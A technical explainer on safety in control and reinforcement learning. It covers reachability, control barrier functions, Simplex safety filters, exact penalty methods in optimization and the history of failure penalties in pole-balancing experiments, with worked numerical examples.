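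A small terminal set makes the controller less useful. If a five-step plan has to end at a standstill, the car can't start any faster than 4 m/s, because half a second of full braking removes no more speed than that. From 20 m/s it needs 25 steps. If $\mathcal{X}_T$ is the whole viability kernel, a one-step plan is enough, but the kernel has to be computed first. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) describes control-invariant sets for nonlinear systems as extremely challenging to compute, if not impossible. A sufficiently long plan would also work, but the required length is generally unknown. According to *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025), a common workaround is to replace the hard terminal constraint with a large penalty for missing the set, in the hope that a later plan will reach it again.

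### Reachability: the worst moment of a trajectory

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes the kernel by means of a special value function. Let $h(x)$ be a safety margin that is negative in the failure set and nowhere else. For the car, $h = d$. The value function is the best achievable worst margin,

$$V_h(x) = \max_\pi \min_{t \geq 0} h(x_t).$$

A return adds up rewards, so many good moments can outweigh a bad one. A minimum depends on the worst moment alone, a contrast that Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, use to explain why such value functions suit safety problems. The recursion changes accordingly. In the form that *CrossSafe* (2026) gives, it is

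$$V_h(x) = \min\left\{\, h(x),\; \max_u V_h(f(x, u)) \,\right\},$$

because the worst moment is either now or later.

Braking fully makes the car's smallest safety margin over time as large as possible, so $V_h = d - v^2/2a$, the distance left after an emergency stop. The kernel is the set of states where $V_h$ is not negative.

The value function also supplies a backup controller, which always takes the action that leads to the highest $V_h$. On its own, this controller is far too cautious. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) points out that controllers derived this way do not let $V_h$ decrease. For a moving car, $V_h$ changes at the rate $-v(1 + u/a)$, which is negative unless the car brakes fully. The backup controller would therefore brake fully even when the obstacle is a kilometre away.

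A *safety filter* combines a task controller with a backup controller. The task controller picks the actions as long as the next state stays in the kernel, and the backup controller takes over only at the boundary. This filter is *least restrictive* because it changes only unsafe actions.

The method's main limitation is the amount of computation it needs. A grid with 100 points per quantity has 10,000 points for the car's two quantities, but $10^{12}$ for six and $10^{24}$ for the twelve that describe a drone's position, orientation and motion. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts the practical limit at about five quantities. Neural networks can approximate $V_h$ for larger systems, but an approximation error can let an unsafe action through.

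### Control barrier functions

A least restrictive filter does nothing until the last moment and then intervenes with full force. A *control barrier function* acts earlier and more gently. It is a function $h$, positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, for which the controller can always satisfy

$$\dot h(x, u) \geq -\alpha\, h(x), \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

The margin may shrink no faster than in proportion to what remains, so it never falls below zero. At each moment, the filter chooses from the actions that satisfy this condition and applies the one closest to the requested action. For many machines the condition is linear in $u$, and a computer can find this action within milliseconds.

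Suppose an object has position $x$ and the controller sets its velocity $u$ directly. It must keep $x \leq 1$. With $h = 1 - x$ and $\alpha = 1$, the condition becomes

$$u \leq 1 - x.$$

At $x = 0.5$, the filter cuts a requested speed of 2 to 0.5. If the task controller keeps requesting 2, the position follows $x(t) = 1 - 0.5e^{-t}$, which is 0.82 after one second and 0.98 after three, and never reaches 1. A least restrictive filter would allow the full speed and stop the object at the limit after a quarter of a second.

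A larger $\alpha$ makes the filter less cautious. With $\alpha = 10$, it doesn't change a requested speed of 2 until $x = 0.8$. The hardware limits how large $\alpha$ can be. If the computer sets the speed only every 0.1 s and $\alpha = 20$, the filter allows a speed of 1 at $x = 0.95$, and the object ends up at 1.05.

The example is easy because the object can stop instantly. The car can't, so its distance $d$ isn't a valid barrier function. The rate of change of $d$ is $-v$, which the brakes do not affect immediately. The function $d - v^2/2a$ does work, but it is the reachability value function again. In this and many other cases, the designer needs to know much of the safe set before writing down the barrier function. With $\alpha = 1$, this barrier function makes the car brake at 2 m/s² when its distance is 40 m and its speed is 20 m/s, whereas a least restrictive filter would not intervene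 for another three quarters of a second.

Designers sometimes use the simple barrier as a shortcut for a machine with inertia. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FAITH* on an object that must stay between $-1$ and 1, with acceleration limited to 1 in either direction and a reward that draws it outside that range. Policies trained with the simple barrier were safe in 99.95% of runs that started in the kernel when $\alpha = 0.5$, and in none when $\alpha = 3$. The cautious setting, $\alpha = 0.5$, gave a return of $-241$, compared with $-219$ for the best safe controller.

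### Simplex: a complex controller and a trusted one

The *Simplex architecture* came from software engineering. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes factories that kept outdated control software because a faulty upgrade could stop production. Running several copies and taking a majority vote does not solve this, because upgrading a minority of the copies has no effect, and upgrading a majority brings the system down if the new version has a bug.

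The Simplex architecture separates safety specifications, which exclude states involving damage or injury, from performance specifications such as response time. A simple, trusted controller meets the safety specifications. A complex controller, which nobody has to verify, runs the machine as long as it meets those specifications too. In a demonstration, a computer balanced an upright pendulum while members of the audience rewrote its control software and inserted any bugs they liked. According to Lui Sha and colleagues, the changes could improve the control but not degrade it. In a 2001 paper, Sha called the principle "using simplicity to control complexity". Crenshaw (2008) built on that paper to develop a general technique for combining two algorithms.

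The switch has to happen while the trusted controller can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls the states where this is possible *recoverable*. A common rule shrinks this set by the furthest the system can move in one time step and switches as soon as the state leaves the smaller set. If the car has a top speed of 20 m/s and a time step of 0.1 s, it can move 2 m per step, so it switches at 27 m instead of 25 m. Once the system is safe and stable again, the complex controller can resume control, as in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025).

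The recoverable set depends on the trusted controller, and a simple controller may recover from far fewer states than the best one. A controller that never brakes harder than 4 m/s² needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, so it must take over 25 m before the edge of the kernel. With *model predictive shielding*, the engineer does not need to compute the recoverable set in advance. A computer simulates the requested action followed by the trusted controller, and allows the action only if the simulation reaches a known safe state, such as a standstill, without failing.

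### How a filter can spoil the task

Most filters choose the safe action closest to the requested one, without regard to its effect on the task. When the car starts 45 m from the obstacle with the reward $-u^2$, a controller designed without the safety requirement never brakes. With a least restrictive filter, the car coasts to the edge of the kernel and then brakes almost fully until it stops, for a return of about $-1{,}270$. Steady braking from the start would have returned $-738$. The filter prevents the crash, but the filtered controller performs 72% worse than a safe policy that plans ahead.

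Another common problem is *chattering*, where the machine jerks back and forth because the task controller keeps commanding unsafe actions and the filter keeps correcting them.

Both problems arise because the designer developed the task controller for a system without the filter. The remedy is to train the policy with the filter in place, so that it learns from the rewards of the corrected actions. In the car example, a policy trained this way would learn to brake earlier because braking late earns less reward.

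*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Nguyen et al., 2025) proves that a perfect safety filter does not lower the best return a safe policy can achieve. The paper treats the filter as part of the environment and assumes that it replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves safe actions unchanged. Whatever a policy requests, the filtered system behaves like one under a safe policy, so no return can exceed that of the best safe policy. The filter also leaves every action of that policy unchanged, so its return is still achievable. The filtered problem therefore has the same optimum as the constrained problem, even though it has no safety constraint.

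The safety requirement may still lower the best achievable return, as it does for the car. The theorem shows only that the filter adds no further loss. A perfect filter requires the entire viability kernel. A filter built on a smaller set excludes some safe policies, perhaps including the best. In tests on a simulated robot car with more than 40 measured quantities, Oh and colleagues used a learned backup controller and checked each action by simulation. They recorded no violations in training, and the final returns matched or exceeded those of unfiltered methods.

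### Training with the filter: the 2024 experiments

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) measured the effects of filtered training on a small drone, the Crazyflie 2.0. In simulation, the drone had to fly a figure-eight in 5 s. The position limits were 5% tighter than the figure, so following it perfectly would have violated them. The filter, a model predictive controller with a terminal set, searched for the safe plan closest to the policy's proposed actions instead of the plan with the highest reward.

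The team changed training in three ways. The filter corrected every action, the reward fell by $\alpha$ times the squared size of the correction (this $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in the barrier condition), and every attempt started from a state that the filter could certify as safe. They compared these policies with others trained without the filter, some of them with a fixed penalty for each step that violated a constraint. In the final tests, all the policies, including those trained without the filter, flew without violations when the filter was on.

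- Policies trained with neither filter nor penalty scored 222 out of 250 without the filter and 200 with it. Policies trained with the filter and $\alpha = 1$ scored 214 with it, and their commands to the rotors changed less than half as abruptly.
- Without the filter, 83% of the training steps violated a constraint. With it, 0.22% did, because the team had softened the filter's own constraints so that it always had a solution.
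- Each training step took five times as long with the filter, but the policies reached a score of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps.

A well-chosen penalty gave nearly as high a final score as the filter. With a penalty of 0.1 per violation, policies trained without the filter scored 210, compared with 214 for those trained with it, a small difference given a standard deviation of about 14. On a real drone, filtered training scored 20% higher than training with no penalty, but only 1.5% higher than training with a penalty of 1. The penalty was much less effective at making training safe. Even with the best setting in the simulation, 67% of training steps violated a constraint.

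Filtered training also made some policies dependent on the filter. When the team switched it off, the score of the policies with $\alpha = 1$ dropped from 214 to 31. During training, the filter had corrected their unsafe actions before they took effect, so these policies were never exposed to the consequences. With $\alpha = 10$, the average score did not drop, but these policies too violated constraints without the filter. Penalizing corrections makes a policy less dependent on its filter, but Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues still advise against removing the filter.

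### FAITH and the case against a single objective

Zhang and colleagues argue for separating safety from performance because combining them interferes with learning. Methods that subtract a penalty from the reward, or adjust the penalty's size with a Lagrange multiplier, use a single policy update for both aims. When the aims call for opposite changes to the policy, the changes partly cancel. A small weight on safety then permits violations, and a large one makes the policy overcautious. Alternating between the aims has the same problem, because one update can undo the previous one. Whether the penalized problem has the right optimum is a separate question.

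FAITH divides the work between separate neural networks. A *safety critic* estimates the worst harm that will follow an action if the best backup then takes over. A filter network learns to change the requested action as little as possible while keeping the critic's estimate below zero. The task policy learns from the task reward alone, with the filter in place. If no safe action exists, the filter approaches the action with the least predicted harm.

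The largest test used a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, which had to walk while keeping its whole body out of a space reserved for people. Without a filter, 80.4% of the walks were safe. With FAITH, 99.95% were safe, and the robot kept 97% of the unfiltered return. The best setting of a simple barrier on the walking speed gave 99.71% safe walks and practically the same return. In a second test, the robot was pushed at the start. FAITH kept 85.5% of these runs safe, one percentage point more than the best barrier, but its return was about 30% lower because the robot had learned to fall away from the protected space instead of trying to stay upright.

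On a standard driving benchmark, the return fell from 19.2 to 9.0 without training through the filter. The evidence that competing updates caused the other methods' failures is weaker. Multiplier methods gave unstable results and penalties showed the expected trade-off, but Zhang and colleagues suggest competing updates only as a possible cause.

FAITH also still uses a penalty weight. Its filter network minimizes the squared change to the action plus $\lambda$ times the predicted violation. Cutting the maximum $\lambda$ to a quarter of its value in the test with the accelerating object reduced the share of safe runs from 100% to 0.01%. The advantage is that $\lambda$ is no longer traded off against the task reward, so the designer can make it large while losing little return. Doubling it lowered the return by less than 1%. The learned filter also has no formal guarantee.

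### Guarantees for larger systems

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) keeps the guarantee without computing the kernel. The method first certifies a small set of states around an equilibrium where a simple linear controller is known to be safe. Reinforcement learning then finds a backup policy that brings the system to this set quickly and without failing. A state counts as safe if a simulation of the backup policy from that state reaches the set in time. Because the simulation checks the result in each case, the learned policy doesn't have to be verified. The last layer of the task policy replaces every requested action with the nearest one that keeps a successful backup available.

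They tested the method on a simulated drone with ten state variables. The drone had to follow a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above a ceiling it was not allowed to cross. They trained ten policies with each method and flew each policy 1,000 times.

| Method | Position error (m) | Safe flights | Worst crossing (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty for violations | 1.00 | 47.3% | 0.62 |
| High penalty for violations | 1.14 | 99.9% | 0.004 |
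| Lagrange multiplier | 1.94 | 58.6% | 1.79 |
| Control barrier function | 3.71 | 100% | 0 |
| Model predictive shielding | 1.99 | 100% | 0 |
| Yun and colleagues, hand-designed backup | 1.34 | 100% | 0 |
| Yun and colleagues, learned backup | 0.59 | 100% | 0 |

The learned backup more than halved the error of the hand-designed one because it could recover from more states near the ceiling. The high penalty also did better than three of the four methods with filters, but with rare violations of up to 4 mm. A filter with a poor safe set can therefore reduce performance more than a large penalty does. No flight was safe when Yun and colleagues removed the safety layer after training. Adding the layer only after training made every flight safe, but tracking was 41–45% worse.

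The guarantee depends on a known, deterministic model of the drone. Eisele and colleagues address the case where no such model is available. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, learns several models from an initial dataset and treats disagreement between them as a sign that their predictions are unreliable. It then uses simulations run with these models to train a filter that avoids both failures and unreliable regions. The filtered policy collects new data on the real system, which expands the reliable region, so the next filter can be less restrictive.

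On a cart that balances a pole, Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per training run. On a two-legged walker with 17 state variables, it reduced failures at least a hundredfold compared with the other methods, and its return was similar to that of a Lagrange multiplier method. A method without a safety mechanism achieved a higher return on both tasks. On the walker, Dyna-SAuR's return stopped improving early, which Eisele and colleagues attribute to slow exploration in high dimensions.

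The filter keeps safety out of the task reward, but its own training uses a failure penalty. It receives a reward of 1 for every step in the safe and reliable region and a single penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$ for leaving it, which ends the attempt. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty is 100, as much as the filter could earn by never leaving.

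## Replacing a constraint with a penalty: the idea in optimization

A failure penalty turns a constrained problem into an unconstrained one. Mathematicians have studied this technique for decades in ordinary optimization, where the unknown is a list of numbers instead of a policy. They usually minimize an objective, so they add the penalty instead of subtracting it.

### From stiff springs to exact penalties

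Richard Courant described a physical version of the idea in *Variational Methods for the Solution of Problems of Equilibrium and Vibrations* (1943), using a stretched membrane clamped along its edge like a drumhead. He replaced the clamp with elastic forces whose energy is $\gamma$ times the squared displacement of the edge. In equilibrium, the displacement at each point of the edge equals the membrane's slope there divided by $\gamma$, so it tends to zero as $\gamma$ grows. Courant regarded every rigid constraint as the idealized limit of very large restoring forces.

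The *quadratic penalty method* uses the same idea to compute solutions. It adds the squared violation of each constraint, multiplied by a weight $m$, to the cost and solves the resulting problem. It then repeatedly raises $m$ and solves again, starting each time from the previous answer. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a chapter of Nocedal and Wright's textbook *Numerical Optimization*, proves that if each problem is solved exactly and the answers converge as $m$ goes to infinity, their limit is a solution of the constrained problem.

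Linear programming already had a method with a finite weight, the "big-M" method, which puts a large penalty $M$ on auxiliary variables that must be zero in the final answer. Burke (1991), in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization*, traces the method to a 1953 textbook but does not identify its origin. I. I. Eremin in 1966 and Willard Zangwill in 1967 then found finite weights for nonlinear problems, using a penalty proportional to the constraint violation instead of its square. In *Non-Linear Programming Via Penalty Functions*, Zangwill generally solves a sequence of unconstrained problems, but in the concave case one, or at most finitely many, is enough.

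A penalty is *exact* if, at some finite weight, the penalized problem has the same solutions as the constrained one.

### A worked example

Minimizing $x^2$ subject to $x \geq 1$ gives $x = 1$. Without the constraint, the minimum would be at $x = 0$.

With a quadratic penalty, the cost for $x < 1$ is $x^2 + m(1-x)^2$. Its slope is $2x - 2m(1-x)$, which is zero at

$$x = \frac{m}{1+m}.$$

This is below 1 for every finite $m$. With a proportional penalty, the cost for $x < 1$ is $x^2 + m(1-x)$, and its slope is $2x - m$. If $m$ is less than 2, the minimum is at $x = m/2$, which violates the constraint. If $m$ is 2 or more, the slope is negative up to $x = 1$. Beyond 1, the penalty is zero and the cost rises, so the minimum is exactly at 1.

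| Weight $m$ | Answer with $m(1-x)^2$ | Answer with $m\max(0, 1-x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 1 |

The squared penalty fails because its slope is zero at $x = 1$, where the objective's slope is 2, so a small step below 1 always reduces the objective more than it increases the penalty. *Exact Penalty Functions in Nonlinear Programming* (Han and Mangasarian, 1979) requires, in its definition of a penalty function, a positive slope at the point where violation begins. Adding a term proportional to the violation to the squared penalty is enough to meet this condition.

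### Why the threshold is the Lagrange multiplier

The number 2 has a meaning apart from penalties. Suppose the constraint is loosened to $x \geq 1 - \varepsilon$. The best cost becomes

$$V(\varepsilon) = (1-\varepsilon)^2 = 1 - 2\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2,$$

so the first small amount of loosening lowers the cost at a rate of 2. This rate is the *Lagrange multiplier* of the constraint.

The penalized problem amounts to choosing how much violation to buy at a price of $m$ per unit, which means minimizing $V(\varepsilon) + m\varepsilon$. Buying none is best if no violation saves more than it costs:

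$$V(0) - V(\varepsilon) \leq m\varepsilon \quad \text{for all } \varepsilon > 0.$$

In a *convex* problem, where the objective curves upward and any mixture of two permitted points is also permitted, each further unit of violation lowers the objective by no more than the one before. A penalty weight equal to the multiplier therefore offsets the gain from the first unit and from every later one. A larger weight also rules out ties between violating and permitted points. With several constraints and a penalty on the sum of the violations, the weight has to exceed the largest multiplier. Han and Mangasarian give the corresponding bound for other ways of combining violations.

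One can find a sufficient weight without knowing the multiplier. Burke reports a bound from Zangwill that uses any point $x_0$ strictly inside the constraint. The bound is the extra cost of $x_0$ over the optimum, plus 1, all divided by the margin by which $x_0$ satisfies the constraint. In the example, $x_0 = 2$ costs 3 more than the optimum and satisfies the constraint by 1, so any weight above 4 is sufficient. This bound is twice the weight needed, and no other choice of $x_0$ makes it smaller.

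### Where a finite weight is not enough

Some problems have no exact weight. For example, the solution to minimizing $x$ subject to $x^2 \leq 0$ is $x = 0$, the only point that satisfies the constraint. But permitting a violation of $\varepsilon$ allows $x = -\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and for small $\varepsilon$ the gain $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is larger than any fixed multiple of $\varepsilon$. With penalty weight $m$, the solution is $-1/(2m)$, which is never zero.

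Burke proves that a finite exact weight exists, at least locally, if and only if the problem is *calm*, meaning that the gain from a small violation is at most proportional to its size. Most problems are calm, and slightly changing the constraint usually makes the others calm too. However, a problem close to one that isn't calm needs a large weight. Replacing $x^2 \leq 0$ with $x^2 \leq 0.01$ gives a multiplier of 5, while replacing it with $x^2 \leq 0.0001$ gives 50.

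Without convexity, the multiplier guarantees only that the solution is better than nearby points. The textbook chapter gives the example of minimizing $-5x_1^2 + x_2^2$ subject to $x_1 = 1$, which has solution $(1, 0)$ and multiplier 10. A proportional penalty with a weight above 10 makes $(1, 0)$ a local minimum. But far from that point, $-5x_1^2$ outgrows any multiple of $|x_1 - 1|$, so the penalized cost has no lowest value whatever the weight. With a quadratic penalty, the penalized cost does have a minimum once $m$ exceeds 5, at $x_1 = m/(m-5)$, which approaches 1 as $m$ grows. Jiao, Pham and Tuyen (2025), in *Exact penalty functions in optimization with unbounded constraint sets*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for exactness when the permitted points may extend to infinity, as they do along the line $x_1 = 1$.

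### Soft constraints in predictive control

Control engineers use these penalties in model predictive control. A gust of wind or a modelling error can put a system in a state from which no plan satisfies every constraint. The optimization then has no solution, and the controller has no action to apply. *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (Köhler and Zeilinger, 2022) states that most implementations deal with this by softening the state constraints, which means permitting violations but penalizing them.

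Engineers usually keep actuator limits, safety limits and stability conditions hard and soften limits that concern comfort or performance, according to *Dealing with infeasibility in multi-parametric programming for application to explicit model predictive control* (Falsone, Bianchi and Prandini, 2023). By contrast, the failure penalty in reinforcement learning softens the safety requirement itself.

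An alternative to softening is to find the earliest time from which the constraints can all hold and enforce them only from then on. This restores them as soon as possible, but can permit large violations in the meantime. Early soft-constrained controllers penalized the square of the largest violation. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000), in *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*, used the sum of the violations instead, so that the controller would violate a constraint only when it had to. The solver can handle the kink in this penalty if each violation is replaced by a new variable $h$, which must be at least zero and at least as large as the violation, and $m h$ is added to the cost. For a linear system with a quadratic cost, the problem remains an ordinary quadratic program.

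Choosing the weight is harder than in a single optimization problem, because the controller solves a different problem in every state. Suppose a heater costs $u^2$ to run at power $u$, up to a maximum power of 3. Keeping the room above its minimum temperature takes a power of at least $\theta$, which depends on the weather. This is the $x^2$ example with 1 replaced by $\theta$, so the multiplier is $2\theta$. A weight of 2 is exact on a mild day with $\theta = 1$, but the coldest day the heater can handle, $\theta = 3$, requires a weight of 6. With a weight of 4, the controller runs the heater at 2 on that day, and the room gets too cold although the heater could have prevented it. When $\theta = 4$, no available power satisfies the hard constraint, but with a weight of 6 the controller still runs the heater at its maximum, which keeps the shortfall as small as possible.

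The weight must therefore exceed the largest multiplier over all states from which the constraints can be satisfied. Kerrigan and Maciejowski proposed a procedure for finding a lower bound on such a weight, but judged it computationally intensive because it lists every combination of constraints that might bind, about a million for twenty constraints. Falsone and colleagues avoid choosing a weight by computing the solution that the controller approaches as the weight grows. This solution minimizes the total violation first and only then the cost. *On the Effect of Constraint Softening on the Stability and Performance of Model Predictive Controllers* describes the usual way of choosing the weight as trial and error.

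Choosing a huge weight has its own risks. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* warns that exactness may be lost if the proportional term is too small, but gives an example where a large one is harmful. Standard soft-constrained controllers also cannot ensure stability, as Zeilinger, Morari and Jones (2014) note in *Soft Constrained Model Predictive Control With Robust Stability Guarantees*. They obtain a guarantee by adding a second kind of softening, applied to the terminal set.

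An exact weight also reproduces any fault in the hard-constrained controller. The car that planned only five steps ahead would still hit the obstacle with an exact penalty, because its first plans violated no constraints.

### The numerical price of a large weight

Increasing the weight on a quadratic penalty makes it a closer approximation of the constraint in theory, but makes the problem harder to solve in practice, because the objective curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. This uneven curvature is called *ill-conditioning*.

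With a second variable, the example becomes minimizing $x^2 + y^2$ subject to $x \geq 1$. With the quadratic penalty, the curvature where the constraint is violated is $2 + 2m$ in the $x$ direction but only 2 in the $y$ direction. *Gradient descent*, which repeatedly moves downhill by a step proportional to the slope, has to take steps small enough for the steeper $x$ direction. With a common step size, one divided by the largest curvature, each step reduces $y$ by the fraction $1/(1+m)$. With $m = 9$, it takes 44 steps to reduce $y$ to a hundredth of its initial value. With $m = 999$, which brings $x$ within 0.001 of the constraint, it takes about 4,600.

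According to the textbook chapter, more sophisticated methods such as quasi-Newton and conjugate gradient also perform poorly. Newton's method, which uses the curvature directly, is less affected by the imbalance, but when $m$ is large, the approximation it uses to compute each step is accurate only in a small region.

A proportional penalty works with a finite weight, but an unnecessarily large weight can make gradient descent overshoot far past the constraint. Suppose gradient descent on the one-variable problem has reached $x = 0.999$ and multiplies each slope by 0.01 to get its step. With a weight of 3, the next step takes it to about 1.009. With a weight of 100, it jumps to 1.98 and takes 34 more steps to return to the constraint, where it may jump again. The optimum is the same in both cases. Massiani and colleagues expect the failure penalty to behave similarly, with larger values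 remaining correct in theory but the smallest sufficient value preferable in practice.

*Augmented Lagrangian methods*, which Magnus Hestenes and Michael Powell introduced in 1969, get an accurate answer from a moderate weight by estimating the multiplier as they go. While the constraint binds, the cost in the one-variable example becomes

$$x^2 + \lambda(1-x) + m(1-x)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is the current estimate. After each minimization, the method raises $\lambda$ by $2m(1-x)$, the slope of the quadratic penalty at the answer. With $m = 9$ and $\lambda = 0$, the first answer is $x = 0.9$, the same as with the quadratic penalty alone, and the new estimate is $\lambda = 1.8$. The second answer is 0.99, with $\lambda = 1.98$, and the third is 0.999. The error shrinks tenfold each time. The quadratic penalty alone would need $m = 999$ for the same accuracy, and a hundred times the curvature.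 As $\lambda$ approaches 2, its term supplies the slope that the squared penalty lacks at the constraint.

### What was missing for reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning program usually has no model from which to calculate the multiplier. Finding the right weight was laborious in predictive control even with a known linear model. An augmented Lagrangian method can estimate the multiplier from constraint violations, but the violations have to happen first, and on a robot, unlike in a calculation, they can do damage.

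The problem is also not convex in the policy. Steering hard left and steering hard right may both take a car around an obstacle, while the average of the two steers straight into it. For policies with adjustable parameters, such as neural networks, the classical theorems therefore guarantee at most a local optimum. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, overcome this limitation for programs that explore as widely as possible under a constraint. Their problem becomes convex when written in terms of how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. They prove that a quadratic penalty leads to a nearly optimal policy when there are finitely many states and actions. The guarantee still permits a small violation, and it applies to constraints on these frequencies, such as a cap on expected cost, rather than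 to a ban on ever failing.

The classical methods also penalize the amount of violation, whereas a crash either happens or does not. In the $x^2$ example, a failure penalty would add a fixed $p$ for any $x$ below 1. The best point that violates the constraint is then $x = 0$, where the total is $p$, compared with 1 at the best point that obeys it. The penalty therefore works if $p$ is greater than 1. This threshold is the total reduction in $x^2$ from violating the constraint, while the multiplier of 2 is only the rate of reduction at the boundary. If the constraint is $x \geq 3$ instead, the multiplier is 6 but $p$ has to exceed 9.

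A fixed penalty also gives a search no direction. It adds the same amount everywhere below $x = 1$, so gradient descent from $x = 0.5$ moves toward 0 even if $p$ is a million, whereas a proportional penalty with $m = 3$ would push it back to 1. Discounting helps somewhat in control problems because a later failure is penalized less, so if $p$ is large enough, a car that crashes on every attempt still scores higher when it brakes and delays the crash.

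## The failure penalty in reinforcement learning since the 1960s

The earliest learning controllers received only a fixed penalty for failure, so their designers had to find some way to guide the search. Most of this work used one task, balancing a pole on a cart. The pole is hinged to the cart and can fall left or right, and the controller pushes the cart in either direction with a fixed force. The controller fails if the pole tips too far or the cart reaches the end of its track.

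### Learning from failure alone

In 1968 Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers described BOXES, a program that learned to balance a pole on a cart by recording how long the pole stayed up. It divided the possible positions and speeds of the cart and pole into regions called boxes. For each box it kept the average time until failure after a push to the left and after a push to the right, and it chose the push with the higher average. A fall lowered the averages for the last few pushes the most. After 600 attempts, the program could balance the pole for 72,000 time steps.

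In *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) used two simple adaptive units to balance a pole on a moving cart. One chose which way to push the cart, and the other, the *critic*, learned to judge how well things were going. Barto, Sutton and Watkins recalled in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks* (1989) that the system's only training information was a signal that the pole had fallen or the cart had hit the end of the track. The problem is now included in Gymnasium, a widely used library of test problems maintained by the Farama Foundation. Its *Cart Pole* documentation describes an option that reproduces the original reward, which is $-1$ on the step that ends in failure and 0 on every other step.

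The feedback was deliberately this sparse. A failure comes at the end of a long series of pushes, and it is hard to work out which of them caused it. Barto, Sutton and Anderson argued that the parts of a larger learning network face problems at least as difficult. The $-1$ was therefore first used to test whether a program could assign credit and blame, and nobody had yet proposed it as a way to make a machine safe.

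Anderson, in *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations*, extended the system in 1987 to networks with two layers. Failure meant a pole more than 12° from vertical or a cart more than 2.4 m from the centre. The critic assigned each state a value $v$, its prediction of the discounted failure signal to come, and the system judged every push by

$$\hat r = r + \gamma\, v(x_{t+1}) - v(x_t).$$

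Until the pole falls, $r$ is zero and $\hat r$ depends only on how the prediction changes. Anderson used $\gamma = 0.9$, so the correct prediction ten steps before a failure is $-0.9^9 \approx -0.39$. (The exponent is nine because the signal on the next step is not discounted.) If a push from that state leads to a state twelve steps from failure, $\hat r$ is $+0.10$, and the system becomes more likely to repeat that push in similar states. If the push leads to a state six steps from failure, $\hat r$ is $-0.14$ and the push becomes less likely. The system can therefore use a failure signal that arrives only at the end to evaluate every action and guide its search. Early in training the critic's predictions are poor, so much of the credit and blame goes to the wrong actions.

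Random pushes kept the pole up for about 12 steps. After 500,000 steps of training, a one-layer system kept it up for 16 steps, while the two-layer system averaged 120,000. The two-layer system dropped the pole about 8,000 times per run while it was learning, which is harmless in a simulation. Jervis and Fallside (1992), in *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, ran the 1983 controller on a real pendulum, and its performance improved with practice. To their knowledge, this was the first time a reinforcement learning controller had learned on a real pendulum in real time. They described balancing as a by-product of avoiding the penalty for a fall.

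### Why the size of the penalty did not matter

If the pole falls at step $T$ and all other rewards are zero, the return is

$$G = -\gamma^T.$$

Because $\gamma$ is less than 1, the score $-\gamma^T$ rises toward zero as $T$, the number of steps before failure, grows. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a fall after 12 steps scores $-0.28$, a fall after 50 steps scores $-0.005$, and a pole that never falls scores 0. A program therefore scores best by preventing failure where it can and otherwise delaying it as long as possible.

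Replacing the $-1$ with $-p$ multiplies every return by $p$ and leaves their order unchanged, so a penalty of a million has the same best policies as a penalty of one. The size can still affect learning, because the adjustments in Anderson's system are proportional to $\hat r$ and a larger penalty makes them larger.

This is the one case where the penalized problem needs no careful choice of $p$. From any state in the viability kernel, every safe policy scores 0 and every other policy scores less, so the best policies are exactly the safe ones. Anderson pointed out that the task has no unique solution, since any path that avoids the forbidden regions solves it. From an unviable state, the best policy is the one that delays failure longest. The car at 20 m and 20 m/s, with steps of 0.1 s and $\gamma = 0.99$, scores $-0.87$ if it brakes fully and $-0.90$ if it doesn't brake at all.

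The result depends on discounting. Without it, a fall at step 12 and a fall at step 12,000 both score $-1$, so the score gives no reason to prefer the later fall. BOXES avoided this by using the time until failure as its score. When two individual trajectories are compared, the time and the discounted penalty always favor the same one, but their averages can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy always lasts 20 steps, while another lasts 10 steps half the time and 40 steps the other half. The second lasts longer on average, 25 steps, but with $\gamma = 0.9$ its average return is lower, $-0.18$ against $-0.12$, because the discounted penalty weighs early failures much more heavily.

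### The first competing rewards

In *Training and Tracking in Robotics* (1985), Selfridge, Sutton and Barto tested the same kind of system under changing requirements. They counted an attempt as successful once the pole had stayed up for 10,000 steps, or a little over three minutes.

Most of their changes were to the machine, and these required no adjustment to the failure signal. A signal that specifies only what counts as failure carries over to a new machine because it doesn't specify how to avoid failing. A system that had learned with a 0.1 kg pole needed 20 further failures to master a 1 kg pole, while a system that started with the 1 kg pole needed 86. The saving was greater on a short track. Learning directly on 2 m of track took more than 250 failures, while starting on 4.8 m and shortening the track in stages took 82 in all.

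Selfridge and colleagues last changed the task so that the system had to avoid holding the pole within 1° of vertical, although that is the natural way to balance it. They added a penalty for being in this region, equal to a tenth of the failure penalty, and the share of time the pole spent there fell from 22% to 8%. When they raised the new penalty, the share fell further, but the system also failed more often because the penalty for hitting the end of the track was now smaller relative to the penalty for being near vertical.

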